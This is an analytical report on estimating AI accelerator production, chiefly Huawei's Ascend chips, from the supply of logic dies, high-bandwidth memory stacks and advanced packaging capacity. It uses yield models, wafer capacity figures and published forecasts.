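# Estimating AI accelerator output from logic dies, memory stacks and packaging capacity

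## What an AI accelerator is made of and how three component counts bound its output

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, and Huawei leads among Chinese designers with its Ascend series. "Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon or the complete packaged device. An accelerator is the packaged device, and it counts as one unit however many pieces of silicon it holds.

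Nearly all leading accelerators contain logic dies, which do the computing; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data close by; and an advanced package, which wires the two together. Companies tend to report revenue by business segment rather than by product, so outsiders often use the supply of these components to estimate how many accelerators a company or country makes.

The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators, HBM and chipmaking tools to China. Officials can judge those restrictions only if they know what China produces despite them and which input it lacks. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, concluded that China lacked memory more than logic. They noted that Beijing had asked Washington to relax the rules on HBM but had not asked for lithography tools. Forecasters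 also need production figures, because the stock of accelerators limits how much AI a country can develop and run. Some proposed international agreements would cap or register AI chips, and their parties would need a way to check one another's declarations.

### From wafer to finished accelerator

The Ascend 910C was Huawei's most capable accelerator in 2025. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei's paper on a system that links 384 of these devices, describes a package in which two identical compute dies share eight memory stacks. Each die has 24 cores for matrix arithmetic and 48 for simpler element-by-element operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts each die at about 665 square millimetres and the total memory at 128 gigabytes (GB), which makes 16 GB per stack.

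Production starts with a logic wafer, a 300-millimetre silicon disc on which a factory prints many copies of the same circuit. Wafers for the 910C come from either TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, or SMIC, China's leading one. Technicians test the copies and saw the wafer into separate dies (dicing). They reject dies with fatal flaws and may keep partly defective ones for lower-grade products. A wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, fewer if the dies are large or the process leaves many defects.

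Different factories make the memory. A memory maker produces dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and bonds them in a stack with vertical connections running through the silicon. Samsung of South Korea supplied much of the 910C's memory, mostly in stacks eight dies high.

Logic and memory have to exchange data over thousands of wires, far more than a circuit board could carry in the same space. An assembler therefore mounts them side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in one package place several dies next to each other on the interposer. Huawei took a simpler route with the 910C. According to the analyst Lennart Heim, as reported by the market research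 firm TrendForce, the 910C has two silicon interposers joined by an organic substrate, making it equivalent to two of Huawei's older 910B accelerators in one package. A 910B has one logic die and four memory stacks.

The completed package goes through a final test. If it fails, the good dies and memory inside it are usually wasted too, so packaging losses raise the demand for every other component. The whole sequence takes months. In Epoch AI's model of the American designers' supply chains, a logic wafer leaves the factory about ten weeks before the accelerator ships. Testing and dicing take one to four of those weeks, and packaging with final assembly and testing takes roughly eight. For Huawei, Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend. Most wafers that a factory starts in the autumn therefore count toward the next year's output. On any given date,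 some dies have already used logic capacity but have not yet been packaged with memory.

### The minimum rule

No surplus of logic dies makes up for a missing memory stack. If D is the number of usable logic dies and d the number that each accelerator needs, M the number of usable HBM stacks and m the number that each accelerator needs, P the number of packages that the assembly lines can start, and y the packaging yield (the share of packages that work), then the number of finished accelerators N obeys

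N ≤ y × min(D ÷ d, M ÷ m, P)

For the 910C, d is 2 and m is 8. Suppose a small country has the supplies below for one year, with no stocks at the start, and that 90% of its packages work.

| | Logic dies | HBM stacks | Packaging starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 100,000 | 320,000 | 60,000 |
| Needed per accelerator | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Packages the supply allows | 50,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Finished accelerators at 90% yield | 45,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 |
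| Unused after 40,000 starts | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

Memory runs out first, and the country makes at most 36,000 accelerators. Overstating the die supply by 20% doesn't change this estimate, but overstating the memory supply by 10% raises it by 10%, to 39,600. Larger overstatements of memory raise the estimate further until the count reaches 400,000 stacks, where dies become scarce and limit output to 45,000. An error in the packaging yield always changes the estimate, because the yield multiplies whichever input is scarcest. At a yield of 80% instead of 90%, output falls to 32,000.

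Some published calculations leave out packaging yield. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote that the 13 million HBM stacks China had procured were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. That figure divides the stacks by eight per chip and makes no allowance for failed packages. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, the same stacks would be enough for 1.3 million working accelerators.

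The rule is less simple when one stock of parts feeds several products. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that 2.9 million dies from TSMC were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Huawei could also have made 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs from them. The first of these alternatives gives twice as many units as the second from the same amount of working silicon, so a unit count alone can mislead.

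Analysts therefore often convert units into H100-equivalents (H100e), which express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, an accelerator that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a product's peak throughput in an 8-bit number format by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 910C does not support that format, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit throughput by the H100's 989 trillion. Patel, Nishball and Xie put the 384-accelerator system at 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 780 trillion for each 910C. A 910C is worth roughly 0.8 H100e, so a million of them are worth about 800,000.

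Converting chip counts to H100e greatly changes comparisons between countries. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million Ascends and 5.9 million Nvidia accelerators, or about one to four. In H100e, they are 880,000 and 23 million, or about one to 26. But H100e measures only theoretical peak arithmetic performance, not memory, networking or software. If one counts only the Ascends that Chinese-made HBM could support in 2026, Nvidia's lead is nearly 200-fold in H100e and 71-fold in total memory bandwidth.

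### The component balance

The minimum rule takes the supply of each component as given. To find that supply, an analyst has to account for what was in the warehouse at the start of the period and what remains there at the end:

opening stock + production + imports = use + scrap + closing stock

In the invented country, the factory produced 100,000 dies. Finished accelerators used 72,000, failed packages destroyed 8,000, and 20,000 went into storage for next year. Of the 320,000 memory stacks, 288,000 went into working accelerators and 32,000 into failed ones, leaving none over. Packaging capacity can't be stored, so the 20,000 unused starts lapse, although a firm can stockpile dies and memory and run its packaging lines harder later.

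Stocks matter a great deal for Huawei, which built many of its 2024 and 2025 accelerators from foreign dies and memory it had collected earlier. An estimate based only on production in Chinese factories would have been far too low for those years. Imports are also hard to count. Patel, Nishball and Xie described Samsung HBM that reached China in packages with a cheap logic die, from which buyers could then unsolder the memory. In November 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, while Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. An analyst who sees those stacks in a finished accelerator cannot tell whether to count them as production, imports or opening stock, and the choice affects any forecast for the following year.

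An estimate for a single company also needs an assumption about its share of the national supply. Epoch AI assigns Huawei 80% of the HBM that China stockpiled before American controls took effect. If the true share were 70%, Huawei's supply from that stockpile would be an eighth smaller than estimated.

### Upper bounds and estimates

The count of one component sets an upper limit on output. It gives an estimate of output only if that component is the binding constraint, meaning the input that runs out first. In the invented example, the die count limits output to at most 45,000 accelerators, which is a quarter more than the country actually made.

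Actual gaps can be much wider. In their forecast for 2026, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues calculated that Chinese logic capacity could support over 5 million 910Cs, but that the 2 million or so HBM stacks they expected from CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, would support only 250,000 to 300,000. Logic capacity was similarly plentiful for American designers. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest consumed about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025 and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of advanced logic capacity, or 12% in a separate calculation. An estimate that assumed all advanced logic wafers became accelerators would therefore have been eight to ten times too high.

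Phone and computer processors take most of the remaining wafers, so this slack seldom means idle machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) treats logic as a softer constraint because accelerator designers could outbid other customers for wafers, while getting more HBM or packaging required new capacity. A government that wanted more accelerators could also move wafers away from phones, so the logic ceiling depends partly on a political choice.

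Market behaviour gives some indication of which input limits output at a given time. By September 2026, Huawei and its competitor Cambricon had sharply raised their prices as HBM costs soared, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Two months later, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM. Huawei would have little reason to do that if it had plenty of memory and too few logic dies.

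A count of the scarcest component can understate maximum output if it omits a source of supply. The forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators for 2026 was based on the assumption that Huawei would have only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's later median of 1.5 million includes 240,000 units with Chinese HBM, which is close to the earlier forecast, although these are a newer model with a quarter less memory. Another 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 750,000 use a slower memory that is not HBM. A safe upper bound must include every source of supply at the top of its plausible range and allow for designs that don't use the scarce component. An estimate uses the most likely value for each source, so it can be too low as easily as too high.

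### What outsiders can observe

Company accounts are the strongest evidence for the American supply chain. TSMC publishes its wafer revenue by generation of manufacturing process, and Epoch AI divides this by an assumed price per wafer. Revenue of $8.01 billion from the 3-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025 gives about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers. Epoch AI also uses company accounts to guess at smuggling. It took the unusual jump in revenue at two distributors of Samsung products, assumed that all of the increase came from HBM at $15 per GB, and converted the increase into a quantity of memory. It calls the result highly speculative, and an ordinary rise in the distributors' other sales would indeed look the same.

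TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on trade reports, which put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025. Epoch AI interpolates linearly between year-end figures, so its estimates don't capture sudden expansions or delays.

Teardowns show where parts came from. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the Canadian firm TechInsights had opened several 910Cs and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. That is strong evidence about those samples, but a handful of devices cannot show what share of Huawei's output used foreign parts. Customs data record quantities, but only of declared goods, and HBM that crosses the border inside another company's package may not be recorded as memory.

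Leaks and press reports of company plans sometimes give a total for checking the component counts. Epoch AI notes that its total of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. The match is weaker support than it looks, because half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 units without HBM, also comes from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans.

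## Logic dies: from SMIC's wafers to working Ascend dies

Apart from a stock of dies made at TSMC, Huawei depends on SMIC for the Ascend's logic, and a leaked shipping target doesn't show whether SMIC can supply enough of it. Analysts who want to check work forward from the factory:

usable dies per year = wafer starts per month × 12 × Ascend share × dies per wafer × die yield

The wafer starts cover every product made on a suitable process, and the Ascend share is the fraction of those wafers that carry Ascend dies. The number of dies per wafer can be calculated from geometry to within a few per cent. Figures for the other three inputs come mostly from anonymous sources and analysts' models, and published figures for each differ by a factor of two or more.

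### Wafer starts

SMIC makes Ascend dies on its 7-nanometre-class (7 nm) processes, N+2 and the newer N+3. The "7 nm" label refers to a generation of technology and doesn't match any particular dimension on the chip. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers per month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and described these figures as conservative.

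*DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), written testimony to a US House committee, gave a similar number, reporting that SMIC expected to reach 50,000 7 nm wafers per month by the end of 2025. Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, got his information from people in the chip industry. They told him that SMIC already had enough Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, for 85,000 wafers per month across two facilities, one of which concentrates on the older 14 nm generation. SMIC was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. It got some in early 2025 from two other Chinese firms, which had stockpiled more than they could use. The minimum rule therefore applies inside a factory too, and an estimate based on lithography machines alone would have been too high.

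In February 2026, Nikkei reported a much lower figure for China's output of advanced chips, less than 20,000 wafers per month, and a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* compares this with SemiAnalysis's model, in which SMIC was approaching 50,000 wafers per month in 2025.

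The two numbers may measure different things. SemiAnalysis models capacity, while Nikkei's sources described output, and a factory can own machines that it can't yet run. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment early without the supporting tools, so the equipment might not form production lines in 2026. That would explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. The bank UBS's estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers per month for 2025 is also ambiguous. Tom's Hardware took it as China's existing advanced capacity, but the UBS note refers to "capacity expansion", which suggests additions during the year. SMIC's own statements are little help, because an executive quoted in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* said that the company doesn't describe any of its facilities as "advanced".

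Factories other than SMIC's will matter more in time. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, reported that SMIC was licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, at the government's direction. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers per month by the end of 2026. Those wafers will hardly affect that year's accelerator output, because JP Morgan, as Tom's Hardware reported, allows about eight months from the start of a logic wafer to a packaged Ascend. On that estimate, accelerators finished in 2026 would come from wafers started between roughly May 2025 and April 2026, when SMIC's capacity in SemiAnalysis's series was closer to 45,000 than to 60,000.

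It is not known how many of these wafers carry Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the share was fairly low, because phone chips are smaller, yield better and made more business sense for SMIC, but that this could change quickly. Allen expected Huawei to keep using 7 nm wafers for phones, laptops, servers and telecommunications equipment. Other SMIC customers also want to make accelerators. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for N+2 wafers could sharply limit Cambricon's planned expansion, and in July 2026 *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described a crowded queue. Forecasts of Huawei's die supply differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million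 dies. JP Morgan, according to 3DTested, expected Huawei to receive 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories that year, and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026.

### Dies per wafer

For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a standard approximation gives the number of whole dies as

N = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the rectangular dies that the wafer's round edge cuts off. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, equal to 106 of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies. About 26 of these would run over the edge, leaving 80. For the 400-square-millimetre dies of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main accelerator for 2026, the same calculation gives 177 minus 33, or 143 when only the final result is rounded.

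These counts are still slightly too high, because the formula ignores the lanes where the saw cuts and the outermost ring of the wafer, which factories can't use. Excluding a ring 3 millimetres wide lowers them to 77 and 137. The die may also be bigger than assumed. Teardowns have measured dies from TSMC, but 3DTested considers it likely that SMIC's version of the 910B die is closer to 700 square millimetres, which would leave room for 76 per wafer.

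A month's output of 20,000 SMIC wafers holds only 1.6 million dies of that size, including defective ones. That is too few to support the claim by Patel and colleagues that at most 20,000 wafers per month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". 3DTested restated the claim as several million chips per year, which fits much better because 20,000 wafers per month hold 19 million dies in a year, and a 20% yield would leave almost 4 million working dies.

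### Defects and die yield

Die yield depends mainly on the size of the die and on the defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. If flaws fall at random and independently of one another, a die of area A on a process with defect density D has A × D flaws on average. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance that it has none:

Y = e^(−A × D)

Chipmakers keep their defect densities secret, so outsiders have to infer them from another product. Epoch AI starts from the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes on N+2. Its die measures 137 square millimetres, and Epoch AI assumes that 70% of these dies work. Solving e^(−1.37 × D) = 0.70 for the defect density D gives about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, as would 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies.

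The same result can be calculated without logarithms. A 910C die covers the area of 4.85 phone chips, all of which must be free of flaws, so its yield is 0.70 to the power of 4.85, or about 18%. That would fall to 8% if only 60% of phone chips worked, and rise to 34% if 80% did. An error of ten percentage points in the phone chip's yield, which Epoch AI assumed rather than measured, would therefore roughly halve or double the estimated supply of Ascend dies.

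Real flaws tend to cluster. A scratch or a badly adjusted machine may ruin one part of a wafer and spare the rest, so that some dies have several flaws and others none. Several flaws in one die do no more harm than one, so for the same average density more dies survive. The negative binomial model allows for this with a clustering parameter α:

Y = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson one. If α is 2 and the phone chip's yield is again 70%, D is 0.285 and the yields of the larger dies rise to 41% and 26%.

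| | Phone chip | Ascend 950 die | Ascend 910C die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area (mm²) | 137 | 400 | 665 |
| Dies per wafer | 459 | 143 | 80 |
| Poisson yield | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| Working dies per wafer, Poisson | 321 | 51 | 14 |
| Negative binomial yield (α = 2) | 70% | 41% | 26% |
| Working dies per wafer, negative binomial | 321 | 58 | 21 |

The choice of model therefore raises the number of working 910C dies per wafer by half, with the process and the phone chip unchanged. It makes less difference to the 950, whose die is closer in size to the phone chip. Stronger defect clustering would widen the gap further. With α at 1, the yield of the 910C die is 32%. Epoch AI says that yield falls exponentially with area because defect density is uniform. This is the Poisson assumption, and it gives the lowest possible yield estimate for the larger die at a given phone-chip yield.

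Neither formula accounts for dies that have no fatal defect but run too slowly or draw too much power. The parametric yield is the share of dies without a fatal defect that meet the speed and power targets. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reported rumours that SMIC's parametric yield was poor, especially for large dies. If the rumours are true, the yield of saleable dies is lower than either formula suggests, unless Huawei can sell the slow ones as a cheaper product.

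### Binning

Huawei can often still sell an Ascend die that has a defect. Each die contains many identical cores, so if one is flawed, the manufacturer can switch it off and sell the die as a lower grade, a practice called binning. Huawei has sold the 910B in several numbered grades, with 24 matrix cores active in the higher ones and 20 in the lower ones.

Its effect on the count can be large. In the Poisson case above, a 665-square-millimetre die has 1.73 flaws on average. If the 24 cores occupy half its area and any flaw outside them is fatal, 42% of dies have no flaw outside the cores. This 42% includes the 18% of all dies that have no flaws at all. Nearly all the others in it have at most four bad cores, so Huawei could sell them with 20 active. Out of 100 dies, it would get 18 of the higher grade and 24 of the lower, for a total of 42, compared with 18 if it required all 24 cores to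 work.

Each lower-grade die has five-sixths of the computing power of a full one, if both run at the same speed. The 42 products therefore have the computing power of 38 full ones. In this example, binning multiplies the unit count by 2.4 and total computing power by 2.1, and lowers average computing power per unit by a tenth. An analyst who multiplies the unit count by the best grade's specification would overstate total computing power by about 11%.

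The gain depends on how much of the die the cores occupy, which is assumed here. If they occupy 30% of the area, only 30% of dies would be usable, while at 70% the share would be 59%. A lower grade does not always indicate a defect. Allen explained that Nvidia made its A800 for the Chinese market by blowing fuses on A100 chips. This slowed their connections to other chips enough to meet the American export limits of the time, but left their processing power unchanged.

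Binning makes "yield" ambiguous. In the example, someone at the factory could truthfully report a yield of 18% or of 42%, and a journalist might not know to ask which dies the figure included.

### Reported yields

Published yield figures for the Ascend range from 20% to 50%, and few come with a definition. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, cited reports from September 2024 of 20% for the 910C and 50% for the 910B. If both accelerators use the same die, defects alone can't explain the difference, but different standards for accepting a die could. Huawei describes the 910C as having 24 active cores on each die, while the 910B also comes in grades with fewer. Under the half-area assumption above, if 20% of dies are perfect, about 45% are saleable, which is close to the reported figures. The match is only suggestive, because it is unclear from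 the reports whether their figures include salvaged dies.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubted a report that the 910B's yield was 20%, arguing that production at that yield would make no financial sense and that the reporter might have misunderstood the source. The financial argument is weak here. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala judged that China's advanced logic factories wouldn't be viable without subsidies, so Huawei and SMIC may well have accepted losses that a commercial manufacturer would avoid.

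In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield close to 40% for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20% about a year earlier. According to Wccftech, the newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter. According to TrendForce's account of the same story, Huawei was aiming for 60%, in line with similar chips elsewhere. The newspaper defined yield as the percentage of functional chips made on the line, so it is unclear whether a die with four cores switched off counts as functional. The figure could also refer to finished packages, in which case the yield of the dies themselves would be higher.

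On 7 March 2025, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* again put the yield at 20%. Fortune (2025) presented this as a rebuttal of the Financial Times and noted that the CSIS figure also came from unnamed people in the industry. CSIS defined its figure more clearly. In the passage reproduced on the forum SemiWiki, it calculated about 80 dies per wafer, of which about 16 were fully functional, and said that an unknown number of the rest were usable in degraded form, so its 20% excludes salvaged dies. The two reports would be compatible if the Financial Times had included them. But the newspaper's sources also said the yield had doubled within a year, and if they used the same definition both times, the process itself had improved.

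The investment bank Mizuho took a middle position for 2025, putting SMIC's yield at about 30% in a forecast of more than 700,000 Ascend 910-series units. Wccftech quoted the forecast without mentioning grades. Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20% for Cambricon's largest dies, which are also made on N+2. *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, pointed out that some of the remaining 80% could become lesser products, so the 20% appears to count only dies that meet the full specification. The evidence from 2026 is less specific, but JP Morgan still considered Ascend yields well below TSMC's.

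The percentages are easier to compare as defect densities. The table converts them with the Poisson formula, treating each percentage as the share of flawless dies.

| Reported yield, 665 mm² die | Working dies per wafer | Flaws per cm² | Same process, 400 mm² die | Same process, 137 mm² phone chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (CSIS) | 16 | 0.24 | 38% | 72% |
| 30% (Mizuho) | 24 | 0.18 | 48% | 78% |
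| 40% (Financial Times) | 32 | 0.14 | 58% | 83% |
| 60% (Huawei's target) | 48 | 0.08 | 74% | 90% |

Epoch AI's assumed yield of 70% for the phone chip is almost exactly consistent with CSIS's 20% for the Ascend. But the Financial Times's Ascend figure requires a phone chip yield of only 83%, which is plausible for a process that SMIC has used for phones since 2023. The phone chip's yield can't settle the dispute unless it is known to within a few percentage points.

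### The smaller dies of the Ascend 950

For the Ascend 950, Huawei kept the two-die layout and shrank each die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield, since it could no longer get much of its supply from TSMC.

Technicians test dies before packaging, so Huawei can pair any two good ones. A wafer with 51 working 950 dies is enough for 25 accelerators, while a wafer of 910C dies is enough for seven. If flaws are clustered, the ratio narrows, with 29 accelerators per wafer for the 950 and 10 or 11 for the 910C. A single 800-square-millimetre die would have the same total area as the 950's pair, but its yield would be only 12%, so a wafer would supply eight.

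Some of the gain comes from using less silicon, and the 950 is a weaker device. Its peak of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second makes it worth about 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.8 for the 910C. Per wafer, the 950 still delivers 2.3 times as much computing power as the 910C on the Poisson model and 1.8 times as much on the negative binomial. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Chris McGuire suggested that the drop in performance might mean Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips at scale. The yield figures support this, but they also show why a weaker accelerator could increase Huawei's total output of computing power.

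All this assumes that the 950's process has the same defect density as the 910C's. But Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950 on N+3, and the defect density derived from the Kirin 9020 is for N+2. N+3 is harder to manufacture. Export controls bar SMIC from the extreme ultraviolet machines that print very fine patterns directly, so it builds them up in several steps with older equipment. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a phone chip made on N+3 and found that its finest wiring had a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, 19% tighter than on N+2. The layer's structure suggested quadruple patterning, which requires more steps and more precise alignment. They examined a few cross-sections, which can't show how many dies SMIC discarded.

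TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 worked for phones but wasn't viable for data-centre accelerators, because their much larger dies would have low yields. According to Epoch AI, one version of the 950 was already in volume production at the time. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggested that smaller dies with advanced packaging, the approach Huawei had taken, could bring reasonable yields and large volumes. A wafer of 950 dies would supply more accelerators than a wafer of 910C dies unless flaws were at least 2.2 times as common on N+3 as on N+2. If they were 1.5 times as common, the yield of 950 dies would fall from 35% to 21%, and a wafer would still be enough for 15 accelerators.

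### Which inputs matter most

To compare the inputs, suppose that SMIC starts 45,000 wafers per month, gives the Ascend 20% of them, fits 80 dies on each and gets a yield of 25%. That makes 2.16 million working 910C dies per year. The table varies one input at a time across its range of published figures and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Range | Dies per year (millions) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
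| Ascend share | 7% to 44% | 0.8 to 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Wafer starts per month | 20,000 to 50,000 | 1.0 to 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Die yield | 18% to 40% | 1.6 to 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Salvaged dies | excluded or included | 2.2 to 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Dies per wafer | 76 to 80 | 2.1 to 2.2 | 1.05 |

The share of SMIC's wafers used for Ascend dies is the largest source of uncertainty. Its lower end is the share of 45,000 wafers per month needed to meet JP Morgan's 2025 forecast at 16 working dies per wafer. Its upper end is SemiAnalysis's maximum of 20,000 wafers out of 45,000. Neither end is an observation, and the lower one depends on a guess about yield. The share also depends on SMIC's capacity, since a given number of Ascend wafers is a larger share if SMIC starts fewer than 20,000 wafers in total. An analyst who knew the number of Ascend wafers would not need to estimate either the share or the capacity.

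Yield and salvage also overlap. If the 40% yield reported in the Financial Times already includes lower-grade dies, adding salvaged dies would count them twice. The salvage row somewhat overstates the uncertainty in an H100e total, because salvaged dies have less computing power than full ones.

These ranges affect whether logic is as plentiful as SemiAnalysis believes. Epoch AI's median for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs. At 80% packaging yield and with the Poisson figures above, the 950s need about 4,400 wafers per month, and the 910Cs need another 6,300 unless dies from TSMC cover them. The total of 10,700 is 24% of a capacity of 45,000, which would leave Huawei with wafers to spare, but more than half of a capacity of 20,000. Phones, Cambricon and other designers waiting for capacity would compete for the remainder, and every 10 million phone chips take about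 2,600 wafers per month. If flaws are clustered, the Ascends need only about 8,000 wafers per month, which is still 40% of Nikkei's upper figure. If Nikkei's sources are right, SMIC's wafer supply could limit Huawei almost as much as memory does.

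## Memory stacks: CXMT's high-bandwidth memory in 2026

Any large supply of Chinese-made HBM for the Ascend has to come from CXMT, which earned almost all its 2025 revenue from ordinary computer and phone memory. Forecasts of its contribution in 2026 ranged from enough HBM for 240,000 Ascends to enough for 590,000. The calculation resembles the one for logic dies, with extra terms for the stacking:

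HBM stacks = wafers started × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

The stacking yield is the share of assembled stacks that pass the final test. Outsiders have to estimate both yields, as well as the number of wafers CXMT uses for HBM. They also have to decide which months' wafers reach accelerators before the year ends, and that choice alone can change the result fourfold.

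### From memory wafer to finished stack

AI processors often sit idle while they wait for data from memory. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* explains that manufacturers stack memory dies to deliver the data faster. A factory first prints memory cells on a wafer, as it would for any DRAM. For HBM, it also etches narrow holes deep into the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry data and power between layers.

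Technicians then test every die, grind the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres and saw it apart. A bonding machine stacks eight or twelve good dies on a base die, which handles communication with the accelerator. Tiny solder joints connect the layers. The completed stack gets a final test before it ships to the accelerator's assembler.

An HBM die is larger than an ordinary DRAM die and has to meet stricter performance targets. In a later SemiAnalysis report, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) therefore expected fewer of CXMT's HBM dies to pass the wafer test. They also estimated that a wafer of ordinary DRAM delivers more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM.

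CXMT can outsource some of this work. Patel and colleagues reported that two Chinese packaging companies, JCET and Tongfu, were building capacity to make the vias and stack the dies, which the established memory makers do in-house. Counting only CXMT's machines would therefore underestimate how many stacks China can assemble.

### How stacking losses compound

A stack works only if every layer works. If layers fail independently and each has the same chance p of surviving bonding, a stack of n layers has a yield of pⁿ.

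| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

Each failed stack also wastes the good dies inside it. Testing the dies before stacking limits this loss. If 35% of the dies on a wafer worked and a factory stacked them eight high without testing, only about one stack in 4,400 would contain no bad die. With testing, the factory loses 65% of its dies once, before stacking, and only the bonding losses compound.

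Wang and colleagues assumed a die yield of 35% and a stacking yield of 70% for CXMT's 8-high HBM3, the generation before the faster HBM3E, which gives an overall yield of about 25%. They put the industry's mature die yield for this generation of DRAM at 85% to 90%. A stacking yield of 70% corresponds to about 95.6% success per layer, and at that rate 59% of 12-high stacks would work.

The number of stacks per wafer also depends on die size. For an assumed die area of 120 square millimetres, the formula for dies per wafer gives 528 dies. Of these, 185 would work, enough for 23 eight-high stacks, and 16 of those stacks would pass the final test. The same wafer would supply nine 12-high stacks. Each would hold 50% more memory than an eight-high stack, but the wafer's total memory would be about a sixth lower.

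These figures are approximate because failures aren't fully independent. DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reported in November 2025 that CXMT had chosen a method that melts the solder joints of a whole stack in one heating step. A fault in that step could spoil several layers at once, which would make the penalty for extra layers smaller than the formula gives. Wang and colleagues considered CXMT's choice of method unsettled. They also expected cracking, warping and heat stress to get worse in taller stacks, which would make the penalty larger.

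### Three forecasts for 2026

Patel and colleagues made their forecast of 2 million CXMT stacks in September 2025. The AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald expected about 7 million, enough for about 590,000 Ascend 910Cs if 70% of packages worked. Epoch AI's later forecast of 240,000 accelerators is for Ascend 950DTs, the version of the Ascend 950 that uses HBM. Their memory would come from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker.

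| | Patel and colleagues | Grunewald | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 2 million | 7 million | 1.2 million (Huawei only, implied) |
| Accelerator | 910C | 910C | 950DT |
| Stacks per accelerator | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Packaging yield | not applied | 70% | 80% |
| Accelerators | 250,000–300,000 | 590,000 | 240,000 |
| H100e | 200,000–240,000 | 470,000 | 120,000 |

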